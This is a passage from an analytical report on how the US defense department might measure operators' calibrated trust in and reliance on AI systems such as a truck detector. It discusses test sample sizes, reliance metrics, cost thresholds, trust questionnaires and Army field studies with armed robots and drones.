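The result no longer applies when conditions change, because the 299 trials sampled only summer desert. Winter may bring snow, low sun and different camouflage, and the miss rate in those conditions can't be calculated from the summer data. Even a change in the mix of familiar conditions can invalidate the result. Suppose the detector misses 0.2 percent of trucks in the open and 10 percent of those parked beside buildings. If 2 percent of the trucks are beside buildings, the overall miss rate is about 0.4 percent. If the unit moves to a town where half of them are, the same model's miss rate rises to about 5 percent.

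A change to the model has the same effect. Retraining the detector on new images may make it better on most trucks and worse on some, and the old trials tested only the previous version. Engineers could argue that the two versions are similar enough for some of the old evidence to carry over, and sometimes they will be right, but that argument needs its own support. If they update the model every month and want to show a limit of 0.1 percent from scratch each time, they need about 2,995 new trials a month.

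Both kinds of change are normal for military AI. Pinelis told testers in 2021 that generalizing from the results of AI tests is "difficult to impossible". The National Academies committee said fielded models are certain to encounter conditions missing from their training data. Kapusta and colleagues therefore call for programs to reassess a system at regular intervals and after major changes. The standard does not cover assurance for a service in continuous operation, which is how a frequently updated model is used for most of its lifetime.

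The 0.95 on the screen is algorithm confidence, and testers have to check separately whether outputs with that score are correct about 95% of the time. A detector can pass all 299 trials while giving many trucks a score of 0.6, and a poor detector can give its mistakes a score of 0.99.

The operator's confidence is a state of mind. The score may influence it, and so may the test report, a recent false alarm, or a sergeant's low opinion of the project. Only this third meaning fits the Pathway's goal for operators, but most of the evidence that would justify an operator's confidence takes the form of the first.

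### Evidence that operators may never see

In an assurance case, how well the evidence supports the claim doesn't depend on who examines it, though a buyer, a regulator and a general may demand different amounts of evidence. The Pathway instead describes justified confidence as something operators achieve. Many operators will never read the assurance case, which may be classified above their clearance, run to hundreds of pages, or be held by a contractor.

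Operators can still have justified confidence if they get it secondhand, as most people do when they board an airliner. The National Academies committee described how this works for military aircraft. Units start out trusting a new aircraft because the Air Force's testers have earned a good reputation over 70 years. Crews then learn from the test results, which include explicit warnings about the aircraft's safe limits, and from classes, simulators and flights. Their confidence is justified because this process usually catches bad aircraft and teaches crews the limits beyond which good ones become dangerous.

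The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force had no comparable process for AI. Testers had not settled their policies and procedures, so operators had no track record to rely on. The report's summary calls for developers to formulate assessments of "user trust and justified confidence" during design and apply them through testing and after fielding. The report also found that the Air Force had no standard way to develop measures of how people and systems work together.

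Even with a good process for passing on test results, the drone operator would learn from the assurance case only that the detector misses at most 1 percent of trucks under the stated conditions, not which trucks it misses. An official deciding whether to buy the detector can work with that overall rate, but the operator has to decide about the box on the screen and needs to recognize when the detector is likely to be wrong, for example because the truck is in shadow. Testers could provide some of that knowledge by breaking down their results by condition, if somebody taught the results to the operator. The rest has to come from experience with the system and feedback on which detections were correct.

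### Could assurance replace talk of trust?

More than a year before the Pathway appeared, the department had paid for an analysis that separated these needs. The analysis, *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, April 2021), was written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization. Tate argued that "trust" in AI covers too many different things to be useful, and proposed that a system is trustworthy to the extent that, when used correctly, it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and that the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly.

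The last condition means that testing has to cover the operator as well as the system. Tate's example is a self-driving car that leaves its driver idle for hours and then needs the driver to act suddenly and decisively. The software may work exactly as its designers intended, but people are so bad at this kind of monitoring that the car isn't trustworthy. Tate also describes AI tools that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in ordinary clinical use. One explanation is that the doctors behaved differently when they knew they were in a study. Soldiers on a test range also know they are being studied, so they may behave differently there than in the field.

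Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorize its use in specified contexts. Whether a system is assured depends on who must decide, how much confidence the decision requires given the risks and benefits, and how much confidence the evidence justifies. Tate criticizes a 2020 report by Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz for saying that testing should "build trust" with both the commander who deploys a system and the operator who decides whether to hand it a task. In Tate's view, the commander needs assurance, while the goal for the operator is appropriate reliance, which depends on interface design, training and familiarity as well as testing. For the same reason, Tate rejects the popular idea that engineers can "build in" trust. Engineers can build in accuracy, but they only partly control how people respond to the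 system, and finding a design that leads people to rely on it appropriately may take a lot of trial and error.

The National Academies committee recommended that the Air Force adopt Tate's framework, which is a clear improvement for officials who authorize systems. They can ask whether the evidence that a detector's miss rate is at most 1 percent in a particular region in summer is strong enough for a particular mission. Other people can check the answer, unlike a report of how someone feels about the detector. If the department had limited justified confidence to these officials, it could have borrowed most of what it needed from the standard.

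Assurance is a poor way to win the public's trust. Tate concedes that the psychology of trust will matter as much as the facts with the public, and recalls that when American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max after a long grounding, it publicized that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. No regulator would accept that as evidence of safety, but passengers who couldn't evaluate a safety file might reasonably have found it more persuasive.

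Operators are the hard case because, as Tate acknowledges, whether they use a system correctly depends in part on how much they trust it. Designers and instructors would still have to understand trust to get good results, so a skeptic could say with some truth that Tate has only renamed the problem. But the third condition changes what the department has to show. Developers could add a claim to the detector's assurance case that trained operators, under the stated conditions, act on no more than a certain share of its false alarms and reject no more than a certain share of its correct detections. This claim does not mention trust, and testers could disprove it by watching operators use the detector.

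## What a measurable state of calibrated reliance would be

The simplest way to measure how operators rely on a detector is to count how often they accept its output, but a seemingly reasonable acceptance rate can hide poor decisions. If the detector is right 80 percent of the time, an operator can accept 80 percent of its reports and still make the results worse.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a truck, and gets 80 right. Two operators each accept 80 of its answers and reverse the other 20. The discerning operator accepts exactly the right ones and scores 100. The random operator can't tell right answers from wrong ones and picks 80 by chance, with this result on average:

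| | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right (80 cases) | 64 | 16 |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 16 | 4 |

The random operator makes 64 + 4 = 68 correct decisions, while accepting everything would have produced 80. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the term "agreement fraction" for the share of decisions that match the system's. Both operators have the same agreement fraction, so it can't show whether either is calibrated.

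Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the general rule. If the AI is right in a share R of cases and an operator with no discernment accepts a share A of its answers, the expected share of correct decisions is

A × R + (1 − A) × (1 − R)

For any AI that does better than chance, this never exceeds R. If A and R are both 80 percent, the score can range from 60, for an operator who rejects 20 right answers, to 100.

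Accepting 80 percent of the answers is also the wrong target for the random operator. To someone who can't tell the answers apart, each one has the same 80 percent chance of being right, so there is no reason to reject any of them unless mistakes are especially harmful. Telling this operator to match their acceptance rate to the AI's reliability would therefore be bad advice.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity as numbers

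The three properties that Lee and See say trust should have are a better guide, but evaluators first need a way to calculate each one.

For calibration, they can ask operators how likely each output is to be right and then group the outputs by the answer. If an operator is perfectly calibrated, 80 percent of the outputs in the "80 percent" group turn out to be right, 60 percent of those in the "60 percent" group, and so on. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It has three parts:

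Brier score = calibration error − resolution + c(1 − c)

Here c is the share of all outputs that are correct. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the confidence stated for a group of outputs and the share of that group that is correct. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of correct outputs and c. Both averages give larger groups more weight.

An operator can be perfectly calibrated just by repeating the average from the test report. With c at 0.8, an operator who says "80 percent" about every output has no calibration error, but also no resolution. An operator who is certain whether each output is right or wrong, and is never mistaken, also has no calibration error but has a resolution of 0.16, the highest possible for that value of c.

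Resolution in the Brier score differs slightly from what Lee and See mean by the word. Suppose an operator gives an 81 percent chance of being correct to outputs that are always right and 79 percent to outputs that are always wrong. The operator gets the maximum resolution score because the two estimates perfectly separate right outputs from wrong ones. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, since a huge difference in capability has produced a tiny difference in trust. The Brier score counts this fault as calibration error, so evaluators should report both resolution and calibration error.

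The two can also change separately. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer, and practiced with an AI that was right 94 percent of the time. Those who saw well-calibrated probabilities from the AI became no better calibrated themselves. Calibration did improve among those who saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Their calibration error fell from about 0.063 to about 0.041 when they later worked without the AI, but their resolution did not clearly improve more than that of the other groups. They seem mostly to have learned to be less sure of themselves. The participants were judging cells and not the AI, so operators judging a detector might behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that showing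 operators accurate algorithm confidence will make their own confidence accurate.

Evaluators can measure specificity by repeating these calculations for each function of the system and each condition. Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time. Evaluators could change the detector's quality partway through a test and count how many outputs operators see before their confidence adjusts. They should test improvements as well as declines, because *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) covers some studies in which users reacted more to declines in reliability than to improvements.

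Liebherr and colleagues define calibrated trust for a given user, system and scenario. By their definition, trust in a system as a whole is calibrated only if it is calibrated for every user in every scenario. No test could establish that, so a finding of calibration has to specify the users and scenarios it covers.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Asking people for a probability with every output is slow, and their answers may not match what they do. Most researchers therefore count decisions, measuring the share of right advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. The discerning operator scores 100 percent on both measures. The random operator accepts 80 percent of advice whether it is right or wrong, and so scores 80 percent on the first measure and 20 percent on the second.

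In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured both rates with an AI that was right on six of every ten problems. On visual puzzles, people who also saw explanations written by a language model accepted 84 percent of the AI's right answers. When the AI was wrong, they found the correct answer only 16 percent of the time. On logic questions from a law school admission test, the figures were 89 and 48 percent. The two groups accepted right advice at similar rates, but the second corrected three times as large a share of the AI's errors. In a smaller study of the visual puzzles, adding explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate, so their extra confidence was not justified.

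Combining the two rates into one score can hide a lack of improvement in one of them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain seems to have come from people following the advice more often, and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as better judgment of which advice was right.

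Acceptance has a further ambiguity, which is that an operator who accepts a right answer may have reached it already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
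- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the original answer.

They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 people who had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30 percent and relative self-reliance was 72 percent. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But it also means that people gave up 28 percent of their right answers for wrong advice, almost the same as the 30 percent of cases in which they switched to right advice. Apparently they were just reluctant to change their minds. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, they switched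 to right advice 39 percent of the time and to wrong advice 31 percent, which suggests a little discernment. The test was also unusual in that the AI was wrong about half of the reviews shown, although the underlying model was 86 percent accurate.

Schoeffer and colleagues object that people may stick to their first answer because they had to give one, and that in many real jobs people see the AI's advice before they answer. Both points apply to Maven, where the yellow box appears with the image. Evaluators could instead have a separate group of soldiers judge the same images without AI. This would provide the uninfluenced baseline that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) considers necessary, though it would not show what any particular operator would have decided alone.

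In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) criticize the usual definition for counting every accepted error as over-reliance, even one that nobody could have detected. They propose comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and distinguishing two ways people fall short of that standard.

Suppose an operator and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 70. In 20 cases, there are visible clues that the AI is likely to be wrong, such as heavy shadow, and the operator is right in 18 of those. The best policy is to overrule the AI in these 20 cases and follow it in the other 80, which scores 18 + 68 = 86. The operator instead follows the AI in only 60 cases and scores 62. Anyone who follows it in 60 cases can score at most 72, because overruling it in 20 more cases loses 17 right answers and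 gains 3. Of the 24 lost points, 14 come from following the AI too seldom and 10 from overruling it in the wrong cases. Telling the operator how accurate the AI is might recover the 14 points, but recovering the 10 would require teaching the operator to notice the clues.

Researchers have not settled on one of these approaches. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three competing views of what makes reliance appropriate. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct advice is "appropriate reliance" under one view, "correct AI reliance" under another and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. The department doesn't have to wait for researchers to agree, but it should choose its measure before a test. Otherwise, a program office could pick whichever measure makes its system look best.

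### How likely is likely enough

None of these counts considers what the mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a piece of advice is right, Cw the cost of acting on wrong advice and Cr the cost of rejecting right advice. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cw, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × Cr. Accepting is better when

(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cr

which is the same as

p > Cw / (Cw + Cr)

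If the two mistakes are equally bad, an operator should accept any advice that is more likely right than wrong. If acting on wrong advice is nine times as bad as rejecting right advice, the operator should accept advice only when p, the probability that it is right, exceeds 9/10. The table gives the total losses for the AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases, with the loss from rejecting one right answer set at 1.

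| Policy | Cw = Cr | Cw = 9 × Cr |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept only the right answers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept 80 at random | 32 | 160 |
| Accept everything | 20 | 180 |
| Reject everything | 80 | 80 |

Without discernment, the best policy is to accept everything in the first column and reject everything in the second, and accepting 80 at random is never best.

The threshold also resolves the Pathway's ambiguity between trust as an expectation and trust as willingness to act. The officer pointing a camera and the officer aiming a missile should have the same belief about the detector but apply different thresholds. An evaluator can test the belief against the detector's record and the action against the threshold, and an officer can pass one test and fail the other.

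Operators can often also check before deciding. Suppose a check shows for certain whether the system is right and carries a loss of 0.5, with Cr at 1 and Cw at 9. Accepting without a check is then best only if p is above about 94 percent, and rejecting without one is best only if p is below 50 percent. Between those values, checking is best. Time pressure raises the loss from checking, which narrows this middle range.

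The consequences of errors also determine which kind of discernment is useful. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that two sets of judgments with the same resolution can support opposite decisions at different thresholds. For example, two well-calibrated officers might use the detector that is right 80 percent of the time. The first can pick out a doubtful tenth of its outputs, of which 35 percent are right, while 85 percent of the rest are right. The second can divide the outputs into halves that are 95 and 65 percent right. Both officers have a resolution of 0.0225. With a threshold of 50 percent, only the first officer improves on accepting everything. With a threshold of 90 percent, the first officer can't act on any output, while the second can act on half of them.

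### What a measurement needs

For a stated task under stated conditions, operators' reliance on a system is calibrated if it meets two requirements. Their confidence in its outputs must match how often those outputs are right, within a tolerance set beforehand. They must also accept an output when that confidence exceeds the threshold implied by the consequences of each choice, and otherwise reject or check it. An operator can satisfy this definition by assigning every output the average accuracy in the test report. If the mission depends on people catching errors, evaluators must also require a minimum level of discernment between correct and incorrect outputs.

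A measurement needs five things, and the Pathway supplies few of them.

| Needed | For a truck detector | In the Pathway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known right answers | A record of where the trucks really were | Plans for testing, monitoring and user feedback, which could produce such a record |
| Stated conditions | Model version, region, season, workload, time available | The principle that trust should suit the conditions of deployment |
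| Representative users | Soldiers with the usual training, free to reject outputs | Operators as the people who should achieve justified confidence |
| A cost judgment | How much worse it is to act on a false detection than to ignore a real truck | No figures or method, though "appropriate" could include the stakes |
| A pass mark | For example, operators accept at most 10 percent of false detections and reject at most 5 percent of true ones | None |

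The last two have to differ between programs, but the department could have told each program to write them down before testing.

Judging the relative harm of errors is the hardest part to delegate to evaluators, because it means comparing outcomes such as a civilian's death and an enemy truck's escape. Commanders and lawyers already make such comparisons, but seldom express them as a ratio. A test doesn't need an exact ratio. If everyone involved agrees that acting on a false detection is between 5 and 20 times as bad as missing a truck, the threshold for acting lies between 83 and 95 percent, and an operator who acts on detections with a 60 percent chance of being correct fails at any ratio in that range.

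Few studies test representative users. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their knowledge. A trained analyst may catch errors that a crowd worker would miss, or may be too busy to look for them.

A fair pass mark depends on what an operator can achieve. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, which is too strict for some systems. If an AI is right 97 percent of the time, its errors follow no pattern, and wrongly accepting its advice is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the operator can do no better than accept everything. That operator fails the test because 97 percent only matches the AI's score. Guo and colleagues' comparison with the best possible decision-maker is fairer, but evaluators would have to work out which clues were available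 to the operator.

Testing also takes longer when the AI is more accurate. To show with 95 percent confidence that operators accept at most 10 percent of wrong outputs, evaluators need at least 29 wrong outputs, and 29 is enough only if the operators reject every one. An AI that is right 97 percent of the time produces 29 errors in about 970 outputs. Evaluators can save time by choosing cases where the AI fails, as Cohen and colleagues did, but soldiers who see an error in every third output will soon become more suspicious than they would be in the field.

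### Plans with no known right answer

Everything so far depends on someone eventually learning whether the AI was right, which may never happen with a battle plan. Even if a strike succeeds, a plan that the commander rejected might have succeeded with fewer losses, and if it fails, the cause may have been bad weather rather than a flawed plan. According to Raees and Papangelis, researchers have mostly studied tasks with fixed right answers, and measures for generative AI, whose outputs often have no fixed right answer, remain largely unexplored.

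This affects operators as well as evaluators. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper about managers, argues that people who keep accepting polished outputs without comparing them with later evidence may become worse at evaluating them. It also warns against checking only that an output is plausible. A planner with a few minutes to choose among ten AI plans is likely to check only for plausibility.

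Some parts of a plan do have right answers. An aircraft either has enough fuel for a route or doesn't, and the sensor errors in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment were also of this kind. Evaluators could plant such flaws in some plans, then count how many flaws the planners catch and how many sound plans they reject. This would test whether planners can tell workable plans from unworkable ones, but only for flaws the evaluators had thought of. It would not test whether planners choose the best of the workable plans.

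Evaluators could ask a panel of experienced officers to rate the plans. A panel can settle clear cases, but if two panels disagree about 15 percent of the plans, their ratings can hardly show that a planner's confidence is accurate to within 5 percentage points. Panels may also mark down a good plan because it is unusual, or overlook flaws in a plan they agree with. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

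Whether the staff should reject an AI plan depends on what they would do instead. They should reject a plan with a 70 percent chance of being workable if they can produce one with a 90 percent chance in the time available. In the later Air Force experiment, only 48 percent of the staff's own plans met the standard, so the same AI plan would be a good choice there. To judge reliance on planning tools, evaluators therefore have to test the staff without the tool too.

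Designers can meet some requirements without knowing which plan is best. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written at MITRE with a co-author from the Air Force Research Laboratory, says that automation should offer several distinct courses of action and help people compare their consequences. To support "calibrated trust", it should also show its information sources, limits and uncertainty. Testers can easily check whether a planning tool displays these things, but displaying them may not improve how planners rely on it. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

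The remaining possibility is to grade the planner's method. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes grading reliance by its outcome from grading it by the strategy behind it. Evaluators could ask whether a planner knew the tool's record on similar missions, checked the constraints it tends to break and compared its plan with an alternative. This fits the word "justified" rather well, because a person can have good grounds for a decision that turns out badly. But the planner's grounds are only good if someone has found out how often the tool's plans fail. Evaluators would therefore still need to know whether some of the tool's plans were right, even if they never find out for the plan under review.

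## Attempts to measure soldiers' trust

A count of accepted and rejected outputs shows what soldiers did with a system but not why. If soldiers act on too many false alerts, retraining might help those who overestimate the detector, but it wouldn't help those who are obeying a commander. Asking soldiers why they acted is the obvious way to distinguish the two groups.

### Questionnaires

In 2000, Jian and colleagues published what is probably the best-known trust questionnaire. People rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7. Seven of the statements express trust, for example that the system is dependable, and five express distrust, for example that it is deceptive. Jian and colleagues based the statements on words that people associated with trust and distrust. They concluded that the two are opposite ends of one scale, so researchers can reverse the scores for the distrust statements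 and average all twelve.

The statements suit civilian machines better than weapons. One of the distrust statements is that the system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome. A soldier could strongly agree with that about a missile that works perfectly, and the scoring would count the answer as distrust.

Wojton and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, for which Tate wrote the critique of "trust" as a term, published the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) in 2020. TOAST has nine statements, also rated from 1 to 7. Four are about understanding, such as whether the person knows the system's limitations, and five are about performance, such as whether the system performs consistently. Wojton and colleagues tried the test on a group of people with military ties and a group of civilians. In both groups, the answers formed the same two clusters, and TOAST scores predicted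 scores on related measures. This is evidence that TOAST measures a coherent attitude, but it doesn't show that people's trust matches how trustworthy the system is.

TOAST's two parts are useful only if evaluators keep them separate. Suppose a skeptical soldier gives 7 to every statement about understanding and 3 to every statement about performance, while an impressed soldier gives 2 for understanding and 7 for performance. Both average about 4.8 across the nine statements. An evaluator who saw only the averages would miss that the impressed soldier rates the system highly while reporting little understanding of it. The understanding score also records only how well soldiers think they understand the system, so an evaluator could check it with a short quiz, for example by asking when a detector is most likely to miss a truck.

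Testers have many other questionnaires to choose from. In *Developing AI Trust*, an article in a journal for professional testers, Razin and Alexander (2024) wrote that there are more than 60 trust surveys for automation, robots and computers, and warned that their reliability and validity vary widely. Razin worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses and Alexander at the department's office for operational testing. They advise testers to decide first why they want to measure trust. A survey with a single score can show whether someone trusts a system, while one with several scores can help explain why. Testers can repeat a short survey during a mission, but a long one has to wait for a break, and tired soldiers give worse answers.

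Researchers also disagree about what such a survey should cover. CSET's *Trusted Partners*, a study of military human-machine teams from a Georgetown University research center, defines trust as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish its tasks. Razin and Alexander also include the expectations that the system will follow laws and norms and that it supports the user's own goals. These expectations matter much more for an armed drone than for a truck detector. A soldier might be sure that the drone will hit whatever it aims at, but not that it will hold its fire near civilians. If a survey combined both beliefs in one score, a commander could not tell which of them needed attention.

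### What soldiers report and what they do

Razin and Alexander point out that surveys can record only what people are aware of. They recommend combining surveys with observations of behavior and physiological measurements, though they say the physiological methods are still being researched. CDAO took a similar position in its April 2024 framework for testing human systems integration, which means designing and testing a system together with the people who use it. CDAO directs testers to combine observations of behavior, surveys and interviews, because each can mislead when used alone and observing behavior does not show why people acted as they did.

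An Army experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020 shows why testers need this combination. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied 12 soldiers who tried out armed robotic vehicles. Eight controlled the robotic vehicles and their guns from inside other armored vehicles, which the other four crewed. After training in simulation and in the field, the eight did live-fire exercises in four crews, each with an operator and a gunner. They reached the qualifying score in 23 of the 28 engagements for which the paper lists results, and most of the failures came from one inexperienced crew.

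The soldiers nevertheless reported little trust in the robotic vehicles. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.57 on average, and gunners rated it at 3.50. The soldiers also did many tasks by hand that the vehicles could have done for them. This behavior was consistent with their low ratings, and distrust may have led them to avoid the automation.

Soldiers also had reasons other than distrust to avoid the vehicles' autonomous mode. The vehicles had technical problems, and the Army had limited their speed in autonomous mode for safety. A soldier who trusted the vehicle completely might still have driven it manually to go faster, so counting how often soldiers switched off the automation would not have shown whether they distrusted it. Brewer and colleagues learned about the soldiers' worries from discussions after each exercise, in which the soldiers talked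 about safety and about failures the system hadn't explained.

The survey answers were also hard to interpret. Gunners rated the vehicles' autonomous driving as poor although they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, the gunners' ratings partly reflected the operators' experience. That may be a reasonable basis for an opinion, but an evaluator who treated the two groups' ratings as independent would count the operators' bad experience twice.

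On average, operators rated their trust in the camera systems at 26 out of 100 and gunners rated theirs at 51, with standard deviations of more than 30 points. Only eight soldiers filled these two roles, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Brewer and colleagues wrote that some soldiers had "less than optimal trust" and expected trust to rise as the vehicles improved. But the low ratings may have been close to right for unfinished vehicles that kept having faults. To find out, the researchers would have had to compare the ratings with how well the autonomous functions worked. They couldn't use the gunnery scores for this because the crews had done so much of the work themselves.

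People can also rely on a system they say they don't trust. Razin and Alexander cite experiments suggesting that people under great stress will follow a robot into mortal danger even when they neither trust it nor think it competent. They also note that overworked operators may rely on a system because they have no alternative. A survey would show low trust in both cases, and a commander who read the results might wrongly expect these people to be cautious.

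Surveys can still help predict reliance. In the earlier laboratory work that Stanton and Jensen describe, operators who reported more trust tended to use the automation more. But even a correlation of 0.5 would mean that reported trust accounts for only a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in reliance. The relationship is probably weaker in combat, where orders and lack of time leave soldiers less freedom to act on their opinions.

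A high trust score can mean that operators trust a system too much. Razin and Alexander's main example is the Patriot missile defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people. They write that the operators had the time and ability to see that the aircraft weren't missiles, but that their training had taught them to trust the system. A survey of those crews a week earlier would probably have found high trust. Razin and Alexander therefore object to designing systems to maximize trust, which they say contractors have an interest in doing. They want testers to assess both trust and trustworthiness and compare the two.

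### A center for calibrated trust

In 2023, the department set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to work on such comparisons. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute leads the center, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsors it. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*, Kim Sablon, the official in charge of trusted AI and autonomy, said that CaTE would bring researchers and testers together to develop a standard process for gathering evidence about AI systems and for "measuring and calibrating trust". The pilot had about $20 million. Sablon expected to continue it through fiscal year 2024 and hoped later budgets would sustain it.

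CaTE's founders described the problem more precisely than the Pathway's glossary. According to the glossary, no method existed to measure user trust. Carnegie Mellon University's April 2024 announcement, *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, describes a lack of "established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches a system's capability. Such standards could be missing even if good methods existed for measuring trust alone.

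CaTE published a guidebook in April 2025. A set of research notes, *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), credits it to Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice and says it covers the development and testing of lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. A second set of notes, *CaTE Guidebook provides recommendations on discussing, designing, and integrating trust* (2026), describes the contents as recommendations and observations drawn from emerging practices, metrics and tools. These fall short of the standards that CaTE set out to develop.

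The notes also quote the guidebook's definition of calibrated trust as a process in which people's interactions with machines "strive to achieve an ideal state" in which people place an appropriate amount of trust in a machine, given its strengths and weaknesses. The mention of strengths and weaknesses is helpful because it implies that a soldier should trust a system more for some tasks than for others.

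However, defining calibrated trust as a "process" is a step backward. Lee and See define calibration as a match between trust and capability, which a person has or lacks to some degree. The guidebook instead defines calibrated trust as the effort to reach that match, so soldiers with complete faith in a faulty drone could be in the middle of that process and so meet the definition. An evaluator would have to test for the "ideal state", and would then need to know how much trust is "appropriate", a word that the Pathway also left undefined.

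### The Army's study for CaTE

The Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory, part of an Army weapons development center at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, handled CaTE's work with soldiers. Its task was to develop ways to measure trust in AI-enabled weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection of data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events. The weapons were mainly armed drones and armed four-legged robots.

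| Event | Soldiers | What they did | Trust surveys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned two kinds of attack without robots, with those projected for 2030, and with a larger set projected for 2040 | After each scenario |
| Live drone demonstrations | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and quadruped | After use |
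| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained on new systems and used them against an opposing force for three weeks, with simulated munitions | Before and after training, then after platoon and company missions |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a quadruped and AI mission-planning systems in platoon exercises | Before and after training, then after the exercises |
| Live fire | 18 with the drone, 6 with the quadruped | Dropped training rounds on fixed targets, or practiced with the quadruped's gun | Before and after training, then after use |

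This is a much better setting for studying soldiers' trust than an online experiment, because the participants had military training and most of them handled real equipment. At several events they answered the survey more than once, so the researchers could see whether training or experience changed their answers. Razin and Alexander stress the need for repeated surveys because people often trust a new technology too much until it fails, and may then abandon it.

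The researchers also recorded what soldiers did and said. They lived alongside units for about a month, starting before the soldiers trained on the new equipment. They put audio recorders on commanders and operators and cameras on operators' uniforms, and filmed the planning, the fighting and the discussions afterwards. Such recordings might show that an operator landed a drone because its battery was low, when a log alone would suggest that the operator had lost confidence in it.

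The virtual environment was probably the best place to study calibration. Mezzacappa and colleagues built it from the terrain and scenarios of the tabletop exercise, and added mistakes that soldiers and machines had made in earlier events. They used it to measure performance and reliance as well as trust. In a simulation, researchers can also tell where every target is and whether the machine was right about it, which is hard on a smoky training ground.

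### A survey for soldiers

Mezzacappa and colleagues used existing questionnaires but also wanted their own. They argued that these were too general for weapons, and that researchers had validated them mainly on civilians or on young military personnel with little operational experience. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises a similar concern, that surveys written for trust in people or in automation may miss what is unique to teams that combine the two.

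The laboratory wrote its survey with help from a major and a sergeant first class, whom it reached through a West Point cadet. The questions concerned actions that could get soldiers killed, such as staying concealed, avoiding fire on friendly troops, providing covering fire and protecting a unit's flank. In many of them, soldiers said whether they would prefer the AI or a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier, for such a task. Soldiers answered some questions with a rating from 1 to 5 and others with true or false, and they could explain their choices in writing.

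The comparison with a fellow soldier makes the questions concrete, but the answers don't distinguish between two attitudes. A soldier who thinks the drone is good and a comrade is better will choose the comrade, and so will a soldier who thinks the drone is dangerous. Whether this is a flaw depends on the definition of trust. Lee and See define trust as the expectation that an agent will help, which a soldier can have about both the drone and the comrade. Razin and Alexander define it as handing over a goal that one believes one could not have achieved better alone. Their definition does include a comparison, but with the soldier's own effort rather than a comrade's.

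To find out what the survey was measuring, the researchers ran a factor analysis on answers from the force-on-force exercise, the engineering event and the virtual environment. Factor analysis looks for sets of questions whose answers rise and fall together, on the assumption that a shared underlying attitude, or factor, causes the pattern. With four factors, the model for a soldier's answer to one question is

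answer = a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + a₃F₃ + a₄F₄ + error

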